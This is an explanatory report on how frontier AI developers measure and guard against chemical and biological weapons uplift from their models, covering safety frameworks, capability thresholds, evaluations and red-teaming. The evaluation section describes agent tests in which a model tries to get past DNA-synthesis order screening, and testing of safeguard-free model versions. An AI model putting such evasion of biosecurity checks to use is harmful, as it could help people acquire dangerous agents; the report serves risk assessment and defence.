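# How frontier AI developers handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks while building more capable systems

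## What are these risks, and why do AI developers single them out?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through poisonous substances, disease, radioactive material or a nuclear explosion. Governments have built almost all of them. People have long feared that terrorists might build them too, but warnings about this have often been wrong. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that several American public figures and political scientists once predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years, which did not happen.

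Since 2023, warnings have also come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all acknowledge that people could misuse their models to make such weapons, and they continue to train stronger ones. Their models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), these general-purpose models learn virology and genetic engineering from papers, books and online discussions, in the same training that teaches them about fan fiction. The company places the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, so the argument depends more on how much a model would raise the small chance of an attack than on whether an attack is likely.

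### Who gets help, and with what

The standard measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. The comparison matters because a model that repeats a textbook adds little for a person who owns the textbook. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* already included the goal of measuring, for each new generation of models, how much faster a model brings someone towards harm than a search engine does.

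In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, said that typing one question and getting a synthesis of the information is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He was responding to early sceptics, who argued that chatbots could provide nothing that search engines didn't already. Anthropic's post adds that a website cannot help in real time when a procedure goes wrong.

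Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich's team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models. She said in *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore cannot remove the danger without also removing some of the benefit. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training altogether, which would make models worse for some research but very hard to misuse.

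How much a model helps depends on who is using it. Developers usually define a novice as someone with some basic scientific education and no experience with weapons. Novices matter because there are so many of them. Attacks are rare partly because few people have both the skill and the desire to kill on a large scale. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, as Transformer noted, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay that AI could change this by lending intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

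A trained scientist already has laboratory skills, so a model would mainly save time or fill gaps outside the scientist's specialty. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about trained scientists than about novices. A state programme has its own laboratories, staff and secrets. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, said in an interview with the institute that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state. She said that early detection, and the prospect that investigators would trace an attack to its source, might deter such a state.

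Which group gains most is still disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, lists the question among its evidence gaps. The answer matters for policy because a safeguard that withholds beginner-level guidance does little against a virologist who needs only one detail.

### From information to harm

In the interview with RAND, Guerra called getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The attacker would face technical and operational obstacles throughout, and would also have to stay motivated through months of failure and risk of arrest.

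A model can give advice at most of these stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes language models as useful for planning, acquisition, guidance on laboratory work and planning a release. But advice does not supply dangerous materials, and restricting access to them has long been a key defence, though skilled people can sometimes get around it. Researchers have studied the release stage less than the laboratory stages. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well, and most tests of AI models concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen.

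The sharpest disagreement is over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as noticing from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready. If laboratory biology depends heavily on such skill, a chatbot's text will not help a beginner much. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. It cites a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and documents conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance through a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses.

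Their conversations show that the instructions were good, but not that a beginner could follow them. Trials with real people have given mixed results. Still, the distinction between written and unwritten knowledge may be less sharp than it once seemed. After OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

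Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back. Nobody can run an experiment to settle the question, because it would require someone to build a weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides keep returning to the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. That March, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people according to the Irish Times and 14 according to Transformer. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the combined toll of this attack and an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 at about 20 dead and thousands ill.

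Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the best account, based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same project, discusses the implications. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities. The head of its biological work had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult made tonnes of material and sprayed it from trucks near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Even a member who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned did not become ill.

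Bleek thought it most plausible that the cult never obtained a harmful strain. Even with one, it would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively. According to CNAS's account of the study's launch, Danzig said the cult had more success with sarin because an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, and the cult's lead biologist knew viruses rather than bacteria. Leaders also hindered the work by exaggerating the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, and by shutting the programmes down several times for fear of the police. Asahara eventually decided that American talk of bioterrorism was a trick to make groups like Aum waste their effort.

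Money, staff and doctoral training were not enough for Aum, which is some reason to think a chatbot subscription would not be either. But Bleek attributed the failures as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and warned that later groups might bungle less. Aum lacked something like an expert adviser in the right specialty, which is roughly what developers fear a model could become. Even sarin could have killed far more people had the cult dispersed it competently. Still, no adviser would have cured the cult's paranoia or made its leaders honest with Asahara. Bleek also cautioned against drawing much from a single and very odd case. The case is evidence that barriers beyond information are real, but it is unclear how many of them good advice would lower.

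### Why biology comes first

Developers concentrate on biology even though Aum found chemical weapons easier to make. Anthropic gives two reasons. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, while most other weapons do their damage locally. Ordinary progress in biotechnology has also made equipment and supplies cheaper and easier to get, which weakens a barrier that existed without deliberate controls. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, depend on materials that states guard closely.

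Developers thus set this priority more by how bad the worst case would be than by how easy an attack would be. Outside opinion is similar. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their top concern was biological threats that could cause a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks.

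*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Taken literally, that increase means 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. These figures are judgements about an event with almost no track record, so they deserve little weight as measurements, but they show how a small probability can justify a large effort.

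The companies also hope to do the most good in biology, and to find customers there. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research and drug discovery. Two months later, its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented advanced AI as both a risk and a means of defence. In October, the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that up to £200 million of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as credits and access to models, not cash.

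### How the companies' warnings changed

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether models could supply the harder steps in misusing biology, which can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards, and suspected similar dangers in the chemical, nuclear and cyber domains. The testimony only outlined the findings and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not check the evidence. It also gave reasons for building the technology anyway, and those reasons have changed little since.

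By 2025, AI companies were warning about these risks in their own models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The following month, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected future models to reach "High" capability, its term for meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. It said that both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors might benefit, and that physical access to laboratories and materials was a barrier but "not absolute". OpenAI said it would not wait for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It also conceded that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test and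 could not definitively predict misuse. An OpenAI staff member told Axios that the safeguards would need "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

The timing fits Amodei's forecast, but Anthropic's claim in 2025 was weaker. It said only that it could not rule out meaningful help, whereas Amodei had warned of models that could fill in every missing piece. By February 2026 the company's wording was stronger again, and Transformer noted that it now justified the protections on Claude Opus 4.6 by the model's "demonstrated capabilities".

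By September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were responding to biological risk by stepping up their testing and vetting users who wanted the more advanced capabilities, according to the Irish Times. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, was passing most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model that the company considered safer. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expected biology to have its own "Mythos moment", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had caused alarm earlier in the year. Hausenloy thought a serious incident was possible within twelve months. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had reached no consensus on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

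### Safety frameworks

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The practice grew out of two sets of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made commitments at the White House that included testing their models for dangerous abilities before release. Amodei told the Senate days later that legislation could go further and make such tests mandatory. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their first frameworks by then. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.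 By September 2025, according to Anthropic, every frontier developer's framework made some reference to biological risk.

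## What have developers promised to do when a model becomes dangerous?

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will take certain precautions before it goes further. The reasons for choosing this form appear in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nobody knows in advance when a dangerous ability will appear. A company that built every safeguard early might spend heavily on protecting harmless models, while one that waited for clear evidence of danger might have nothing ready. Deciding beforehand which abilities will require precautions should avoid both mistakes.

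A company's staff and outside experts first identify threats by working out how someone might use a model to cause a disaster. They may start with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and look for places where a model could help, or start with what models can do and ask where that might lead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a threat: the path to harm must be plausible, the harm must be severe, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it, the harm must be out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons on this basis, while nuclear and radiological weapons remain a subject of research.

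Next, the company sets a capability threshold for that threat and tests new models against it. A model that crosses the threshold may still be safe to release, because safeguards can keep attackers from using the ability, but the company has to show that they do. At OpenAI, staff write a report that lists each way the harm could happen, a safeguard against it, and evidence that the safeguard works. They might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people can get access. If the case isn't good enough, the company has to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or not release it. At the highest thresholds, it may have to stop development.

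### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in the system cards the company publishes with its models. A model crosses CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 when a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists in the world who could take such a project from design to release. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and perhaps hundreds of such specialists worldwide.

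For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-1 it will keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2 it will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

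Anthropic's recommendation to the industry at CB-2 is more demanding. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It does not promise to reach that level on its own at this threshold.

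Anthropic's plan for CB-2 does not require it to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, but only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and a model could cross CB-2 without meeting that condition. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not commit to it.

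OpenAI's lower threshold, High, resembles CB-1. It covers models that help novices with a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI compares that help with what novices could do with the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI does not have to add the misuse safeguards for training or internal use.

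A model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can use connected tools and equipment to make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must then reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The halt could therefore be short if OpenAI already had a standard ready. The 2025 framework doesn't include one, though OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

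Events in 2026 gave some idea of how OpenAI treats a Critical model, although the danger was cyberattack, not biology. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the others continue. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also cited a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down.

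On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. In November, the company released GPT-6.2. It judged both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The Critical finding slowed OpenAI's work and led to new safeguards, but it did not end development or prevent a release. This is only a rough guide to how a Critical finding in biology would be handled, because defenders cannot respond to a biological attack with a software patch.

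OpenAI's practice has also gone beyond its written framework, which dates from April 2025. The company said in August that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI still uses the categories High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for each.

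Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), in May 2025 the company looked for whether a model could give significant help to an actor with few resources, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google described some of the precautions that follow as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic also made this distinction when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

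Meta starts from a possible outcome, that small groups of low or moderate skill could succeed at complex chemical or biological work. It then rates the risk as Moderate, High or Critical for the planned type of release, which may be closed, limited or open-weight (anyone can download the model). Microsoft defines three levels of ability, while Amazon defines one, the point where a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The table uses the May 2025 wording for these three companies and Google DeepMind.

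| Developer | Help to people with limited expertise | Help to experts, or with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon with catastrophic potential | CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist in creating a novel weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological one without human intervention |
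| Google DeepMind | Significant help to a low-resourced actor, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | No separate threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Also considers help to highly skilled actors |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful help to people with some scientific education in developing and delivering a known weapon. Critical: significantly lower barriers for low-skilled people | Medium: some help to experts with a known weapon. High: meaningful help with a novel one. Critical: meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel one |
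| Amazon | Expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No separate threshold |

### Who decides

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who run the business also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

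At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The decision takes the form of a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Because these reports do not accompany each release, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy requires Risk Reports to cover certain models that only Anthropic's staff can use, but the conditions for including them concern misaligned AI and automated research, not chemical or biological weapons.

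OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

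### Ability and risk

The Forum compared its members' biological thresholds in May 2025 and found that they differed only slightly. Each company asked whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus. An industry body has some reason to present its members as agreeing, but the companies' own wording supports the finding, and Anthropic's later CB-1 still fits it.

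The companies agree more about whom to worry about than about how much help is too much. They define their thresholds in terms of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what counts. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions. Amazon's threshold also differs by including the word "reliably", since a model might help a novice succeed once in many attempts without making success reliable.

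These thresholds are all based on what a model can do. A company could instead set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It might start by estimating how much the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic would rise with more capable models, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* does. The company would then have to state the largest increase it would accept, perhaps 0.1 percentage points, and show that its safeguards kept the increase below that.

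The difference matters because risk depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get materials, and how well the safeguards work, as well as on what the model can do. A model that crosses a capability threshold may add little risk if only a few vetted scientists can use it. A company could also increase the risk without crossing a new threshold, by loosening its classifiers or offering the same model to many more people. OpenAI partly allows for this by reassessing a model when the company significantly changes the conditions of release, for instance by publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it).

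The Forum prefers capability thresholds because companies can test what a model does far more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. It considers them a better guide than limits on computing power, which are simple to measure but indicate danger less reliably. Because information alone may not be enough to build a weapon, the Forum advises companies to treat non-expert uplift mainly as a signal to assess the risk further or add safeguards.

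Companies do consider risk when they judge those safeguards, but they state the standard in words, not numbers. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for a High model.

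That criticism is fair, and it applies to other frameworks too. A numerical limit would not solve the problem on its own, because any estimate of the chance of an attack would rest on very little data, and a company could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit. Without a numerical limit, however, outsiders can check whether a company assessed the risk but will struggle to show that it accepted too much.

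### What happens if a competitor goes first

Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI measures novice uplift against the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as other companies release better models. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, Microsoft considered what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Amazon looked for uplift beyond publicly available research and tools.

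With a moving baseline, a company has less need for an explicit exception for competitors, because if a rival has already released an equally helpful model, the company's own model adds little and may not cross the threshold. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the best existing tool, and every company considers a tenth too small to matter. After eight such releases, the chance would have more than doubled without any model crossing a threshold.

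A fixed baseline avoids this, but it may require costly safeguards to block help that attackers can easily get elsewhere. OpenAI addresses this problem with a separate clause, which says it may lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

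These conditions prevent a company from relaxing its safeguards quietly, but may still let it relax them substantially. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, a company can argue that almost any relaxation adds little to the overall risk, because attackers already have an alternative. It can also easily remain more protective than a developer with no safeguards. If several companies used similar clauses, each could weaken its safeguards slightly towards those of the least protective company and still keep its promise.

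In 2025 Google's clause was broader. The company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It could also adjust its security levels for a model if the model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models, and if those available models had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Demonstrated harm is a questionable test for weapons that are so rarely used, since a model could be dangerous for years before an attack showed it.

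Anthropic's whole policy takes competitors' behaviour into account. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore promises only the measures it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do, and recommends the rest.

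An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can. The third commitment also covers other models. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay. These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay when a capable competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation its argument is mainly about.

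If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, its policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

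### Too wide a gap?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a large gap between their two thresholds. CB-1 concerns someone with an undergraduate degree and a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns replacing one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in a project that could cause a new pandemic. A model might greatly speed up a trained biologist's work on a known agent, or do most of a specialist's job on a novel one, and a company could still place it below the upper threshold. This gap matters because most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained scientists than about novices.

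The gap also affects how companies read evidence. Anthropic can conclude that a model has crossed CB-2 only if it has reason to believe the model could stand in for a specialist from beginning to end. It cannot test this in full, so it relies on partial measures such as written tests and trials of single steps. One step where the model still fails, or where the evidence is uncertain, is enough to conclude that the model has not crossed. An honest assessor could therefore keep reaching that conclusion while the model improved at everything else.

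Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, yet it introduced protections for both. This was cautious, but it was also discretionary. A company under more commercial pressure could have reached the same conclusion from the same results and added no protections for CB-2.

One proposed remedy keeps the existing thresholds as red lines and adds warning levels between them. Each warning level would concern a particular obstacle to making a weapon and would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much faster people in a trial finish a task with the model, or how often a human has to correct its advice. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers stronger safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and a company that chose not to act would have to explain why.

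A company can define more levels, as Microsoft does. Microsoft's Medium level covers some help to an expert with a known weapon, which neither CB-1 nor High covers as literally worded. But extra levels are useful only if the company acts when a model reaches them. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels below High in 2025 because it did not use them in carrying out its framework.

More warning levels would also have drawbacks. A model can do well on a measurable task without making an attack much more likely, and safeguards triggered too early would hinder legitimate research. Companies would still choose the tasks and the cut-offs, so they could set levels that their models were unlikely to reach soon.

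A simpler approach is to act when a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this when it activated ASL-3 in 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has done this "out of an abundance of caution". The approach puts the burden of proof where supporters of intermediate levels want it, without requiring anyone to define new levels. Its weakness is that a company may be unable to rule out that a very capable model has crossed the threshold long before the model is truly dangerous. The company would then have to choose between applying its strictest safeguards for years and accepting some doubt. Warning levels agreed in advance would be most useful at that point, because they would limit how much the company could decide after seeing the results.

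## How do developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Developers cannot test these thresholds directly. Instead, they test a model on parts of the work, such as finding out why an experiment failed, and infer how much it could help with the whole task. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that their leading models had crossed the lower biological threshold but not the upper one. OpenAI based the first conclusion on high scores and the second on low scores, which are harder to interpret.

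### What each kind of test can show

The simplest tests are sets of questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates or working towards them. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of experts on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the average score of 36 experts as 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 55.8%.

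Knowledge tests are easy to repeat, and a model's score is easy to compare with a person's. But the tests overstate how useful a model would be in practice, because each question supplies the relevant facts and often the possible answers too. A beginner in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice. Only a trial with human participants can measure how well beginners do this.

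OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication so that a model could not have learned the answers online. They then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to explain in its own words what went wrong.

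Other tests give the model a long job and the tools to do it. A model working this way, called an agent, runs software, looks at the results and decides what to do next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two such tests. In ReproBAIT, the agent must rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the scientific papers about it. In Advanced Screening Evasion, it tries to get round the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. Agent tests can show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, which a list of questions cannot. However, a model may fail because it ran out of time or lacked the right software, so a poor result is weaker evidence of its ability than a good one.

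In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and try to draw out something dangerous. Unlike a fixed test, this lets them follow up surprising answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for information about existing and novel threats using short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The details are secret because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outsiders cannot check the two experts' opinion.

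Testers can also run any of these tests on a version of the model without its safeguards, often called "helpful-only" or "railfree". The public version usually has at least two layers of protection: training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers block others. Testing the public version shows roughly what an ordinary user could get, while testing a railfree version gives a better idea of what the model can do, and of what someone might get by stealing it or defeating its safeguards. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with full protection, with only the classifiers switched off, and with neither layer, so it could compare the results and tell which layer was providing the protection.

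### Ruling an ability out

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes different evidence from showing that it has one. OpenAI assumes that learning laboratory skills, especially how to fix failed experiments, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. A model that is poor at troubleshooting therefore probably can't help a novice much. Good troubleshooting removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a novice would succeed with the model's help. Showing that would take a test closer to the real task, such as a trial in which beginners do laboratory work with the model.

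In 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it would treat the product as High as a precaution, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. More than a year later, OpenAI still described its treatment of GPT-6 Astra as precautionary and added that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. A High rating in biology therefore means that OpenAI cannot rule out serious help to novices, even if it has not observed any.

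The rating is even less informative about chemistry. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical weapons. These tests would not show whether a model is better at one than the other.

A low score can rule out an ability only if the test measures something an attacker would need and the testers got the model's best performance. Getting the best performance is hard. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompts, more training, longer runs or different software might bring out more ability. This matters less at OpenAI's High threshold, where a good score leads to stronger safeguards and a mistake would mostly cause inconvenience. It matters more at Critical, where OpenAI relies on a low score to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

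### What refusals do to a score

When a model refuses a question, evaluators can't tell whether it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore reports two scores, one with no credit for refusals and one that counts every refusal as correct. The second is meant as a cautious upper limit. The table shows both scores for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's four tests for High, along with OpenAI's indicative threshold for each test. The thresholds are based on experts' results, and most are the score that about a fifth of the experts reached or beat.

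| Test | Questions | Threshold | No credit for refusals | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
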